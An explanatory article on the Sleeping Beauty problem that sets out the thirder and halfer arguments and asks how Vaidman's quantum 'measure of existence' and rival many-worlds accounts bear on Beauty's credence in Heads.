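# The measure of existence of quantum worlds and the Sleeping Beauty problem

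## What is the Sleeping Beauty problem, and why bring many worlds into it?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about rational belief. A woman agrees to sleep through an experiment in which the experimenters wake her once if a fair coin lands Heads and twice if it lands Tails, each time making her forget that she woke. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to the coin having landed Heads? Most philosophers who have written on the puzzle answer 1/3, and a minority answer 1/2. In *The measure of existence of a quantum world and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Groisman, Hallakoun and Vaidman (2013) replaced the coin with a quantum measurement and looked for the answer in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own world.

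### The experiment

On Sunday the experimenters explain the procedure to Beauty and put her to sleep. They toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday. After each awakening they give her a drug that erases her memory of it and put her back to sleep. Nothing in the room shows the date, so she can't tell a Monday awakening from a Tuesday one. Each time she wakes, they ask for her credence that the coin landed Heads, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

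Arnold Zuboff devised examples of this kind in unpublished work, and Robert Stalnaker, who learned of them from that work, gave the puzzle its name. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein included a version in a 1997 paper on decisions under imperfect recall, giving reasons for two different answers without endorsing either. Philosophers took it up after Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) argued that the answer is 1/3. By the time of Winkler's *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), there were about a hundred articles on the problem. People who answer 1/3 are called thirders, and people who answer 1/2 are called halfers.

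### Elga's argument for one third

When Beauty wakes, she knows that she is in exactly one of three situations:

- H1: the coin landed Heads and it is Monday
- T1: the coin landed Tails and it is Monday
- T2: the coin landed Tails and it is Tuesday

Only H1 involves Heads, so her credence in Heads is simply her credence in H1, written P(H1).

Suppose the experimenters told her the coin had landed Tails. She would know that she was in T1 or T2. Both feel the same from the inside, and the same things happen in the world in both; only her location in it differs. She should therefore give them equal credence. Elga infers that her credences in them were also equal before she was told the result, so P(T1) = P(T2).

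Suppose instead that they told her it was Monday. She would then know that she was in H1 or T1. The experimenters wake her on Monday whatever the coin does, so they can wait until Monday night to toss it. Elga holds that the timing of the toss should make no difference to her credence, and so assumes the later toss. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, nobody has yet tossed the coin, and since it is fair, her credence that it will land Heads ought to be 1/2. H1 and T1 are therefore equally credible once she knows the day, and hence P(H1) = P(T1).

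All three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3.

The step about Monday has attracted most of the criticism. Zhang (2026), who defends the halfer answer in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, takes up an objection from Marc Burock. If the coin is tossed on Monday night rather than Sunday, a Beauty who hears "it is Monday" also learns that the coin hasn't been tossed yet. Zhang argues that because she has different information in the two versions, Elga isn't justified in carrying the 1/2 over from the Monday toss to the Sunday toss.

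A second argument for 1/3 relies on counting awakenings. If the experimenters run the experiment 100 times, the coin will land Heads about 50 times, which gives about 50 awakenings, and Tails about 50 times, which gives about 100. About one third of all awakenings therefore follow Heads. Beauty cannot tell her awakening from the others, so her credence in Heads should be 1/3.

Both sides accept the arithmetic, but the frequencies alone do not determine which one Beauty's credence should match. Halfers reply that one ought to count tosses, half of which are Heads. Zhang compares the case to a gambler who wins 1 on Heads and 2 on Tails, and who finds that a third of the winnings came from Heads but does not conclude that the coin favours Tails. Winkler observes that the halfer reply weakens if one asks Beauty how confident she is that today is Tuesday, because that question is about the awakening,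 and awakenings then seem the natural thing to count.

### David Lewis's argument for one half

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 with an argument of great simplicity. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2, because she knows that the coin is fair. She also knows on Sunday that she will wake at least once, whichever way it lands. When she does wake, she learns nothing that bears on the coin, and a rational person does not change her mind for no reason. The usual formula for revising a credence in the light of evidence, Bayes' theorem, gives the same result if the evidence is just that the experimenters wake her at some point:

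P(Heads | woken) = P(woken | Heads) × P(Heads) / P(woken) = (1 × 1/2) / 1 = 1/2

Lewis agreed with Elga that T1 and T2 deserve equal credence. If Heads keeps 1/2, then, Tails has the other 1/2 to divide between its two awakenings, 1/4 each. Now let the experimenters tell Beauty that it is Monday. She strikes out T2 and rescales what remains:

P(Heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, after she learns it is Monday |
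|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| David Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

Lewis's 2/3 is awkward because it makes Beauty, who knows what day it is and how the experiment works, two-thirds confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land Heads. Lewis could not use Burock's objection, because he accepted that the experimenters might as well toss the coin on Monday night.

Lewis accepted this result and tried to explain it. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom 2006) reports his view that when Beauty hears that it is Monday, she gets evidence about the future, "namely that she is not now in it", and that this evidence properly raises her credence in Heads by 1/6. Bostrom replies that if news about where she is in time can be evidence about the coin toss, then so might the news that she is now in the experimental phase and it is no longer Sunday.

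(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Bostrom's rejoinder is simple: if news about where she stands in time can bear on the coin, then so might the news that she is now in the experimental phase and no longer in Sunday.")

Lewis gave no reason for counting one piece of news and ignoring the other. Some halfers, known as double halfers, avoid the 2/3 by keeping Beauty's credence at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. To do this, they have to give up the ordinary rule for revising credences, which rescales 1/2 and 1/4 to 2/3 and 1/3.

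### Evidence about one's own place

Self-locating beliefs, such as "today is Monday", concern who, when or where one is. A person could know everything that happens in the world and still lack such a belief. For example, if the experimenters tell Beauty that the coin landed Tails, she knows the whole course of the experiment but not which of its two awakenings this is. "The coin landed Heads" is not self-locating, because its truth does not depend on who considers it or when.

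Both camps must decide whether purely self-locating evidence can change a belief about what the world is like. Elga accepts that Beauty learns nothing on waking that rules out a way the world might have been, but he argues that her credence in Heads should still fall from 1/2 to 1/3. On Sunday, her location in time was irrelevant to the coin. When she wakes, it is relevant, because her credence in Heads is 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by her credence in each day, which is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. Elga admits that this violates the Reflection Principle, which requires a person who is certain of holding a given credence tomorrow, with no new information or mental mishap in between, to hold it today.

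Other thirders argue that Beauty does learn something. Winkler describes a variant, due to Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius, in which the experimenters wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. If it is Tuesday and the coin landed Heads, they tell her so after fifteen minutes. When she wakes, she considers all four combinations of day and coin result equally likely. If fifteen minutes pass and she is told nothing, she rules out Tuesday and Heads, and her credence in each of the other three becomes 1/3. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, reaches a similar conclusion with a Beauty who dreams. Her credence in Heads is 1/2 during the dream and drops below 1/2 when she takes into account that someone has woken her today.

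The thirder position also has an awkward consequence. Bostrom imagines that after Tails the experimenters wake Beauty on a million further days. Elga's reasoning then gives her a credence in Heads of 1 in 1,000,002, so she is almost certain of Tails even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Both Elga and David Lewis let self-locating evidence change Beauty's credence about the coin, Elga when she wakes and Lewis when she hears the date, and both reach uncomfortable conclusions.

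### One photon, two worlds

Quantum mechanics supplies a coin of a different kind. Send a single photon, a particle of light, at a half-silvered mirror, which is as likely to reflect it as to let it through. Call reflection Heads and transmission Tails. After the photon meets the mirror, physicists describe it by a quantum state with two parts:

(1/√2) |reflected⟩ + (1/√2) |transmitted⟩

The number in front of each part is its amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they cannot be probabilities, but the squares of their absolute values are never negative and add up to 1. Under the Born rule, the probability of each outcome is this square, which here is 1/2 for Heads and 1/2 for Tails.

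In the textbook account, a measurement makes the state collapse: one part survives, at random, with the probability that the Born rule assigns to it, and the other vanishes. The many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett's work of 1957, does without the collapse. The detector and the person reading it are made of particles too, so they join the state:

(1/√2) |reflected⟩ |observer sees Heads⟩ + (1/√2) |transmitted⟩ |observer sees Tails⟩

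Both parts persist, and each is a world, or branch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), which Vaidman wrote and last revised in June 2026, defines a world as the totality of large objects in a definite, classically described state. There is one Universe, which contains all the worlds. The observer now has two successors, who remember the same past and are each convinced that the photon did just one thing.

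The many-worlds interpretation removes chance from physics, which creates a problem about probability. Normally, giving Heads a probability of 1/2 means allowing that it may not happen. In many worlds, Heads and Tails both happen, and the observer knows this beforehand. The probability cannot reflect a gap in the observer's knowledge either. The state at one time fixes the state at every later time, but someone who knew the complete state would still have no answer to "Which result will I get?", because the observer who sees Heads and the one who sees Tails are equally that person's successors.

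Counting worlds gives the wrong probabilities when the amplitudes differ. If a mirror reflects a third of the light, there are still two results, and counting one world for each would make the probability of reflection 1/2, but experiments support the Born rule's 1/3. A believer in many worlds must therefore explain why the squared amplitudes should guide anyone's expectations.

### The observer who has not looked

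In Vaidman's thought experiment, an experimenter takes a sleeping pill before a quantum measurement with two outcomes, A and B. While he sleeps, his assistants carry him to room A or room B according to the result. When he wakes, they ask him which room he is in before he opens his eyes. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that this question has a definite answer for each of his successors, but neither successor knows it. Each can therefore assign a probability to being in room A or room B. The thought experiment does not determine that probability, so Vaidman adds the Born rule as a postulate.

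The man with his eyes shut knows that both results occurred, but he lacks a self-locating belief about which world he is in. Beauty is in a very similar position if she knows the coin landed Tails, because she then knows that the experimenters wake her on both days but not which day it is. Zhang points out that in both cases an event is certain to happen, yet the person's credence that she is the one now witnessing it is less than 1. In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2006), Peter Lewis (not David Lewis) finds a branching structure in both cases. Sunday's Beauty has two continuations, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. The drug prevents Tuesday's Beauty from remembering Monday, much as the observer in one world has no access to the observer in the other.

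Beauty's situation differs in part from that of the man with the sleeping pill, who is uncertain only about which world he is in. If the experimenters use the photon as their coin, Beauty wakes not knowing which world she is in or, if it is the Tails world, which day it is.

Another, more specific reason to use a quantum coin is that it makes Beauty's belief about the result self-locating, meaning that it is about where she is. Vaidman points out in *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* that if many worlds exist, "the photon was reflected" can only mean that it was reflected in this world. Beauty then only has to divide her credence among the places where she might be. She no longer has to use evidence about her own place in the world to revise an opinion about the world as a whole, the step David Lewis objected to.

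Bringing many worlds into the problem started a second dispute, though it should have made the problem easier. Vaidman concluded that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/3, while Peter Lewis concluded that anyone who accepts many worlds must answer 1/2. Groisman and colleagues took up the unresolved question of what credence in Heads Beauty should have when she wakes if the coin is a quantum coin, both results occur, and the worlds she might be in have amplitudes.

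## What is a world's measure of existence, and how does it give one third?

Vaidman turns the amplitude of each world into a weight by squaring it. He writes the quantum state of the whole Universe as a sum of worlds,

|Ψ⟩ = α₁|ψ₁⟩ + α₂|ψ₂⟩ + …

and calls |αᵢ|² the measure of existence of world i, written μᵢ. If the world in which the photon meets the half-silvered mirror has measure 1, the Heads world and the Tails world each have μ = (1/√2)² = 1/2.

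A world's measure of existence is the number that the Born rule uses as a probability. In the many-worlds interpretation, it is the world's share of the total quantum state, and Vaidman has to show why that share should guide anyone's beliefs.

### From a thinking neutron to Sleeping Beauty

Vaidman introduced the measure of existence in *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron*, a 1996 preprint published in 1998. He imagined a neutron that could feel and remember, and sent it into a beam splitter, which splits neutrons as a half-silvered mirror splits light. Suppose the neutron's world has measure μ and the beam splitter gives the two exits amplitudes α and β. Two worlds result, with measures μ|α|² and μ|β|². Vaidman postulated that the neutron's probability of finding itself in one of them is the measure of that world divided by the measure of the world that split. For the first exit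 this is μ|α|²/μ = |α|², as the Born rule requires. The original μ cancels, so the probability doesn't depend on the measure of the neutron's original world, which nobody knows.

People cannot feel their world's measure of existence, and a neutron in a world of tiny measure has the same mass and spin as any other. Vaidman allows that there is in some sense "more" of a world with a large measure, but he holds that it is no more real than a world with a small one. The word "existence" can suggest otherwise, and Vaidman concedes in *Ontology of the Wave Function and the Many-Worlds Interpretation* that his term is "somewhat controversial".

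He first applied the measure to Beauty in *Sleeping Beauty in Quantumland* (2001), drawing on joint work with the philosopher Simon Saunders. He listed the three situations in which she might wake, weighted each by the measure of its world, and got one third for each. Groisman and colleagues returned to the problem in 2013 and recommended the measure as a general tool for rational decision-making.

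### What the sleeping pill adds

Vaidman's rule requires someone who is ignorant of something, and the sleeping pill creates that ignorance. In the original story, the neutron takes the pill and wakes inside a detector with its eyes still closed. Outside observers have no such ignorance, because they tell the two neutrons apart by their locations. But each neutron can think of itself as "I" without referring to a place, so it can be ignorant of where it is.

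In the version with a human experimenter, the rooms have identical interiors, so he could not work out which one he was in even from a complete description of the quantum state. Even in an ordinary experiment, the worlds separate shortly before anyone becomes aware of the result, and the pill only prolongs this interval.

Moving the sleeper to a different room also matters. Sebens and Carroll, in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), likewise base probability on ignorance after the split. Vaidman objects that the observer they describe is in the same state, body and mind, in both worlds. She is therefore present in both, and there is no fact about which world is hers. The same objection seems to apply to Beauty if she wakes on Monday in the same bed and condition regardless of the photon's result. The experimenters can avoid it by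 moving her, while she is asleep, to one of two matching rooms according to the result.

### Why credence should follow the measure

An observer's ignorance of which world he is in does not by itself determine what credence he should give each world. Tappenden (2019) describes the difficulty in *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction*. After a measurement with two outcomes, there are two observers who have not looked at the result. Neither can tell which one he is, so each should apparently give each world a credence of 1/2, whatever the worlds' amplitudes, which is the same wrong answer that counting worlds gives.

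Vaidman (2014), in *Quantum Theory and Determinism*, answers by starting from a case in which equal credences are plainly right. A particle's state divides into three identical wave packets (localised parts of the state) at distant places A, B and C:

(1/√3)|A⟩ + (1/√3)|B⟩ + (1/√3)|C⟩

Vaidman sets up the experiment so that the observer also ends up in three matching states. Swapping the labels changes nothing, so the probability of finding the particle at A is 1/3.

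Now suppose that someone far from A uses a beam splitter to merge the packets from B and C into a single packet, D. The state becomes

(1/√3)|A⟩ + √(2/3)|D⟩

Only two outcomes remain, but the probability of A must stay at 1/3 because nobody has touched A. If a distant operation could change the odds there, people could use it to send signals faster than light, which relativity forbids. Counting worlds would instead raise the probability of A to 1/2. Since A has probability 1/3, D has probability 2/3, and these are the squares of the two amplitudes. Splitting the distant packets further or distorting them would not change the probability of A either. Vaidman concludes that this probability depends only on the absolute value of A's amplitude.

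He also argues in the other direction, from unequal worlds to equal ones. The two worlds just described have measures 1/3 and 2/3. In the D world, someone sends an unrelated photon at a half-silvered mirror, and that world splits into two, each of measure 1/3. There are now three worlds of equal measure, and D occurred in two of them, so counting worlds gives D a probability of 2/3. For less simple ratios, further splitting can make the worlds' measures as close to equal as one likes.

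Someone who assigns probabilities by counting worlds could reply that the unrelated photon did raise the probability of D from 1/2 to 2/3. To rule this out, Vaidman needs a principle stated in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation?* (2022), that when a world splits, the probability of being in it equals the sum of the probabilities of being in the worlds that come from it. The principle is hard to reject, because without it an observer's odds would change whenever an irrelevant event split her world.

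McQueen and Vaidman (2018), in *In defence of the self-location uncertainty account of probability*, turned the symmetry argument into a proof. They assume the quantum formalism, a symmetry principle, and a locality principle, which says that distant actions make no difference here. Gao (2025) finds a tension in their derivation. An observer can be ignorant of which world she is in only if she has already branched, yet McQueen and Vaidman also appear to use a mathematical description that presupposes she has not. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, still considers justifying the Born rule an unsolved problem for many worlds.

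Vaidman thinks that an advocate of collapse can use much the same argument as the proofs, so they give many worlds no particular advantage. He also points out that every derivation assumes at least that probability depends on the quantum state, and he treats the rule as a postulate that observation confirms. Under this rule, which Tappenden named the Born–Vaidman rule, an observer's probability of being in a particular world is proportional to that world's measure of existence.

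### Betting for one's successors

An experimenter usually has to act before the measurement, when he has nothing to be ignorant of. Vaidman advises him to care about his successors in proportion to their measures. If a beam splitter sends a tenth of the neutron's measure to one detector and nine tenths to the other, he should bet on the first at odds of 1 to 9. His successors will collect the winnings or bear the losses. Before they look at the result, they all have the same information and so the same credences, so they would all want him to have placed the same bet.

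The advice also covers cases where some successors don't survive. In "quantum Russian roulette", a quantum measurement decides whether the player dies. Peter Lewis had argued that a believer in many worlds should agree to play if death is instantaneous, because the player would never experience losing. Vaidman replies that the worlds containing dead successors have a large measure, which is a good reason to refuse.

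The philosopher David Albert objected that uncertainty of Vaidman's kind "comes too late, if it comes at all". People want probabilities in order to decide what to do, but on Vaidman's account they get them only after the measurement. Vaidman grants that there is no genuine probability beforehand. He says the experimenter has an illusion of probability because his successors will have genuine probabilities.

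Tappenden defends the reply by considering a world of real chance. Someone there who has not yet seen the result of a measurement would bet exactly as she would have before it. If betting had closed before the measurement, she would regret not having bet. She can foresee this regret, so she has a reason to bet early, and an experimenter in many worlds can reason the same way about his successors. Tappenden thinks this fully answers the objection. That seems right for betting, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks, as Albert does, that a theory must provide a probability before the measurement.

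The objection is weaker against using the measure in Beauty's case, because the experimenters ask for her credence when she wakes. By then the photon has hit the mirror, and she can meaningfully ask where she is.

### The alien's bet

Vaidman argues that the measure of existence can matter for the world one already lives in, as well as for comparing the worlds that come out of a measurement. In his 2014 review, he imagines an alien who convinces an observer that it can make large objects interfere, as physicists now do with single particles. The observer performed a quantum measurement a minute ago, so she knows how the measure of her world compares with that of the parallel world where the other result occurred. The alien then offers her a bet on her next experiment.

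Physicists can already do to photons what the alien could do to the observer. In an interferometer, one half-silvered mirror splits a photon's state between two paths and a second brings the paths together. Physicists can tune the device so that the contributions from the two paths cancel behind the second mirror and no photon arrives there, even though someone who knew about only one path would expect the photon to pass that mirror half the time. The alien could alter the observer's twin in the parallel world, memories included, until the twin matched her exactly. It could then use interference between the two worlds to cancel the result she had bet on.

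The cancellation can be complete when each path has a measure of 1/2, but if one path has 0.9 and the other 0.1, the probability at the chosen exit cannot fall below (√0.9 − √0.1)²/2 = 0.2. An observer whose world has a smaller measure than the parallel one should therefore refuse every bet, because the alien can arrange any outcome. If her world has the larger measure, she can accept some bets.

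This gives the measure of a present world a practical meaning, even though no one inside that world can detect it. It supports the Born–Vaidman rule only indirectly, because the observer in the story knows which world she is in. The measure affects her bet through what the alien can do to her experiment, whereas Beauty needs it to decide how strongly to believe that she is in one world or another.

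### The calculation

Let the experimenters use the photon as their coin. On Monday they wake Beauty in both worlds, and on Tuesday only in the Tails world:

Monday: (1/√2)|Heads, awake⟩ + (1/√2)|Tails, awake⟩

Tuesday: (1/√2)|Heads, asleep⟩ + (1/√2)|Tails, awake⟩

The 2014 review misprints the second state, with Beauty awake after Heads and asleep after Tails; Zhang reproduces it correctly.

There are four combinations of day and result, and the squared amplitude of each is 1/2. When Beauty finds herself awake, she can strike out Tuesday in the Heads world. Three possibilities remain:

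μ(H,Mon) = μ(T,Mon) = μ(T,Tue) = 1/2

Her credence in Heads, written Cr(H), is the measure of the one Heads awakening divided by the total for all three:

Cr(H) = μ(H,Mon) / [μ(H,Mon) + μ(T,Mon) + μ(T,Tue)] = (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3

The total is 3/2 because the sum counts the Tails world twice, once for each day. Dividing by this total makes the credences add up to 1, although Zhang objects that this normalises amplitudes that were already normalised. If the experimenters tell Beauty that it is Monday, the last term drops out and her credence in Heads becomes 1/2, as Elga said it should.

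With equal amplitudes, however, the measures do no visible work, since anyone could reach 1/3 by counting the awakenings. An unequal quantum coin brings out the difference. As an illustration worked out here rather than taken from Vaidman, let the Heads world have measure p and the Tails world 1 − p, and let the experimenters wake Beauty once after Heads and N times after Tails. The same steps then give

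Cr(H) = p / [p + N(1 − p)]

| Measure of the Heads world (p) | Awakenings after Tails (N) | Cr(H) by measure | Cr(H) by counting awakenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1,000,001 | 1/1,000,002 | 1/1,000,002 |

In the third row, the Heads world has twice the measure of the Tails world, which exactly offsets the extra Tails awakening. Someone who only counted awakenings would still answer 1/3. The last row, Bostrom's case of a million further days, shows that the thirder's most awkward result is just as awkward with a quantum coin.

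### One world, two awakenings

The formula also assumes that each Tails awakening carries the full measure of its world, which is not part of quantum mechanics. One could instead divide the measure of the Tails world equally between its two awakenings, giving 1/4 to each. With the same quantum state, Beauty's credence in Heads would then be (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2, which is the halfers' answer.

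Vaidman can defend the full measure by saying that nothing reduces the Tails world's measure between Monday and Tuesday. On his account, only splitting divides a world's measure, and waking someone twice does not split a world. Other quantum events will no doubt split the Tails world overnight, but the measures of the resulting worlds still add up to 1/2 on Tuesday.

This shows that the Tails world has a measure of 1/2 on each day, but not that Beauty should give each day in that world as much credence as she gives to Monday in the Heads world. The symmetry argument compares packets that exist at the same time, and the principle about sums applies to worlds that come from a split. Neither covers Monday and Tuesday in the Tails world, which are successive times in a single history. Laboratory results can't settle the question, because they are evidence only about the measures of the two worlds,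 and someone who divides the Tails measure between the two days accepts those measures too.

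## Why do others get one half from the same quantum coin?

Vaidman counts Monday and Tuesday in the Tails world as two places where Beauty might be, and gives each the full measure of that world. Peter Lewis also compared days with worlds in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (*Analysis*, 2007), but he concluded that a believer in many worlds has to answer 1/2.

### Peter Lewis's dilemma

Lewis starts with an experiment without a coin. On Sunday the experimenters tell Beauty that they will wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, with the usual drug in between. He compares her with a blindfolded observer who, under the many-worlds interpretation, measures the spin of a particle whose "up" and "down" results have equal amplitudes. In both cases one person has two successors, and neither successor can tell which one she is. The observer assigns credence 1/2 to "the result is up in this branch", and Beauty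 assigns 1/2 to "today is Monday".

Before the event, however, people treat the two cases differently. On Sunday Beauty is certain that she will wake on Monday and on Tuesday. Advocates of many worlds want the observer to give only 1/2 to "I will see up", although she knows that one of her successors will see it. Simon Saunders and David Wallace defend this number by saying that a person about to branch is genuinely uncertain about what she will see. Vaidman says that she should act as if she were uncertain, and David Papineau and Hilary Greaves say that the number measures how much she cares about each successor. Lewis takes no side among these defences and claims only that if one works for the observer, it should work for Beauty too, because her experience branches in the same way.

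If the two cases must be treated alike, either the observer must reason like Beauty or Beauty must reason like the observer. An observer who reasons like Beauty gives each result a probability of 1 before the measurement. Lewis thinks this rules out the many-worlds interpretation, because it contradicts the Born rule, the part of quantum mechanics that experiments test. On Sunday, a Beauty who reasons like the observer gives a probability of 1/2 to waking on Monday and 1/2 to waking on Tuesday, as if the experimenters were going to toss a coin and wake her on only one of the two days.

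If Beauty reasons like the observer, she should treat Tails on the original coin as if it led to a second toss, which decides between a Monday awakening and a Tuesday one. She then expects exactly one awakening however the original coin lands. She therefore learns nothing about that coin by waking, and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. Lewis adds that it makes no difference whether the original coin is ordinary or quantum. Denying that the observer is uncertain before she branches does not avoid this result. Every advocate agrees that the observer should behave exactly as if she were uncertain, and a Beauty who behaves that way will bet on Heads at even odds when she wakes.

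Lewis concludes that anyone who accepts many worlds must be a halfer, but he does not say in the paper whether to give up many worlds or the thirder position. Zhang reads him as preferring 1/3. Three years later, in *Credence and self-location*, Lewis (2010) proposed a different solution, in which Beauty gives credence 1/2 to "the coin landed Heads" and 1/3 to "the coin landed Heads and it is Monday". Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, objects to giving these statements different credences, because Beauty knows when she wakes that they are either both true or both false.

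### One coin and two coins

Lewis mentions an obvious difference between his two cases, which is that branches have amplitudes and days do not. He sets it aside because it has no bearing on whether anyone can assign probabilities before the branching. It does bear on what Beauty should believe when she wakes. If the experimenters really do toss a second quantum coin after Tails, the Tails world splits in two, and the state becomes

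(1/√2)|Heads, awake Monday⟩ + (1/2)|Tails, awake Monday⟩ + (1/2)|Tails, awake Tuesday⟩

Each Tails world now has a measure of 1/4. In the original experiment, one Tails world of measure 1/2 contains both awakenings.

| | One quantum coin | Two quantum coins |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Measure of Tails, Monday | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Measure of Tails, Tuesday | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Total | 3/2 | 1 |
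| Credence in Heads on waking | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Credence in Heads on learning it is Monday | (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 | (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3 |

The two-coin column reproduces David Lewis's numbers, including his awkward 2/3, which makes sense with two coins. Heads guarantees a Monday awakening and Tails makes one only half likely, so learning that it is Monday is ordinary evidence for Heads. The experimenters also cannot put off both tosses until Monday night, because they need a result to know whether to wake her that morning.

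The 2013 reply to Peter Lewis relies on this difference. According to Zhang's summary, Groisman and colleagues argue that the second toss changes Beauty's situation. If the Tails world has measure 1, Monday and Tuesday each have measure 1 in the original experiment and 1/2 after a second toss. If Beauty knows that the coin landed Tails, she gives Monday a credence of 1/2 either way, since 1/(1 + 1) and (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/2) are equal. The factor of two affects her credence only when there is a Heads world to compare with, so it cancels in the case from which Lewis drew his analogy but not in the case to which he applied it.

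### Two awakenings in one world

Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *A thirder and an Everettian* (2009), had already answered Lewis without calculating any measures. They say that a spin measurement leaves two branches of reality with one result in each, while Tails leaves one branch that contains both awakenings. A believer in many worlds has to give credences below 1 only to futures that branch, so on Sunday Beauty can remain certain that Tails would bring two awakenings, and she need not imagine a second toss. Papineau and Durà-Vilà conclude that believers in many worlds can look at the puzzle as everybody else does and have just as much reason to be thirders, though they do not derive 1/3 from this argument.

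Lewis (2008), in *Reply to Papineau and Durà-Vilà*, stood by his conclusion. According to Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *Reply to Lewis*, he argued that the underlying physics contains no branching. Branches emerge only on a large scale, through decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings stops parts of the quantum state from interfering with one another. On this view, both cases involve a single world in which someone is uncertain of her location. He added that even a real metaphysical difference could not matter if the two people's evidence is alike. Papineau and Durà-Vilà answered that rational credences follow objective probabilities, which for believers in many worlds are the squared amplitudes of branches that decoherence has separated. Decoherence does not separate Monday from Tuesday, so each awakening has a probability of 1.

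Wilson thinks this conflates two questions. Beauty is certain to wake on Monday, but somebody is just as certain to see "up". When she wakes, she wonders whether it is Monday now. Papineau and Durà-Vilà have not explained why the difference between days and branches should affect her answer. The measure of existence offers an explanation, since branching divides it and a second awakening does not.

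Peterson (2009), in *Qeauty and the Books*, also answered Lewis. Wilson reads Peterson as arguing that the two awakenings belong to one person, so Beauty can wonder whether she has woken before. If Tails produced two successors who each woke once, Peterson would accept 1/2. Wilson objects that personal identity is vague. Cases can vary gradually from a single sleeper to two distinct ones, and somewhere in between the right credence would have to jump from 1/3 to 1/2. Vaidman's rule avoids the jump because the measure of a world does not depend on who wakes in it.

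Papineau and Durà-Vilà also saw a possible problem with Vaidman's own theory of probability. In that theory, an observer adopts the credences her successors have before they look at the result. If Beauty on Sunday likewise adopts the credence she will have on waking, she should be only half confident that she will wake on Monday, which is what Lewis's analogy requires. Papineau and Durà-Vilà were not sure that the reasoning carries over, but they thought that if it does, Vaidman's theory is at fault. Lewis declined to rely on this argument because he doubted that Vaidman meant to derive uncertainty before branching from ignorance after it.

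The unequal measures can meet this worry if the earlier self values bets by her later selves' measures rather than their credences. If people care about their successors in proportion to measure, as Vaidman advises, a ticket that pays £1 to the successor who sees "up" is worth 50p before a spin measurement. On Sunday, in the experiment without a coin, a ticket that pays £1 when Beauty wakes on Monday is worth £1, because Monday has all of her world's measure. If she used her later credence instead, both tickets would be worth 50p and Lewis's analogy would hold. The cases don't differ in ignorance, since each person's credence afterwards is 1/2. Vaidman therefore needs the measure to guide action in its own right, which he postulates rather than derives from anyone's ignorance.

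### Swapping Monday and Tuesday

Sebens and Carroll derive the one-coin and two-coin answers from their Epistemic Separability Principle, that the credences a person gives to events in one part of the universe should not depend on what happens elsewhere. They get the Born rule by applying this principle to a quantum measurement. For Beauty they need a stronger version, in which it also doesn't matter where or when the person and her duplicates exist. They illustrate it with Dr Evil, who lives in a laboratory on the Moon and learns that philosophers have built an exact replica of it on Earth, including a duplicate of him. Swapping the two laboratories would leave the universe exactly as it was, so he should give equal credence to being in either.

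According to the argument about Beauty, she should give equal credence to the Monday awakenings in the Heads and Tails worlds because those worlds have equal amplitudes. She should also give equal credence to the Monday and Tuesday awakenings within the Tails world because swapping them changes nothing, just as with the laboratories. Each of the three awakenings therefore gets a credence of 1/3.

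Sebens and Carroll then consider a version with three branches, in which a second measurement after Tails decides which day Beauty wakes. Here the Born rule gives 1/2 to Heads and 1/4 to each Tails awakening. They conclude that the thirder is right about the first experiment and the halfer about the second, and think this solves Lewis's mystery. In his blog post *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse*, Carroll calls it a rare case in which the quantum version of a problem is easier than the classical one.

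Their general rule gives each possible awakening i the weight wᵢ = |αᵢ|², where αᵢ is the amplitude of the branch that contains it, and sets

P(i) = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

They note that Groisman and colleagues proposed essentially the same rule. In 2001 Vaidman had said only that, "failing any other information", Beauty's credences should be proportional to the measures of the worlds. Sebens and Carroll argue for this from contestable premises. They allow that ignoring when a duplicate exists may be more controversial than ignoring where it exists. They must also assume that Beauty is in exactly the same physical state on both mornings, which they admit is unrealistic.

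*Objective and Subjective Solomonoff Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics* (2018) defends 1/2 on the ground that the coin toss is the only physical event that introduces uncertainty, and the toss has only two objectively distinct outcomes. It treats physically copied observers differently because the copies all really exist. On this view, an extra copy of an observer affects the probabilities, but an extra awakening of the same observer does not. Sebens and Carroll's principle rules out this distinction. Anyone who finds the distinction natural has a reason to doubt that time and place are interchangeable, and without that premise Sebens and Carroll cannot get from the Born rule to 1/3.

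### Has Vaidman normalised twice?

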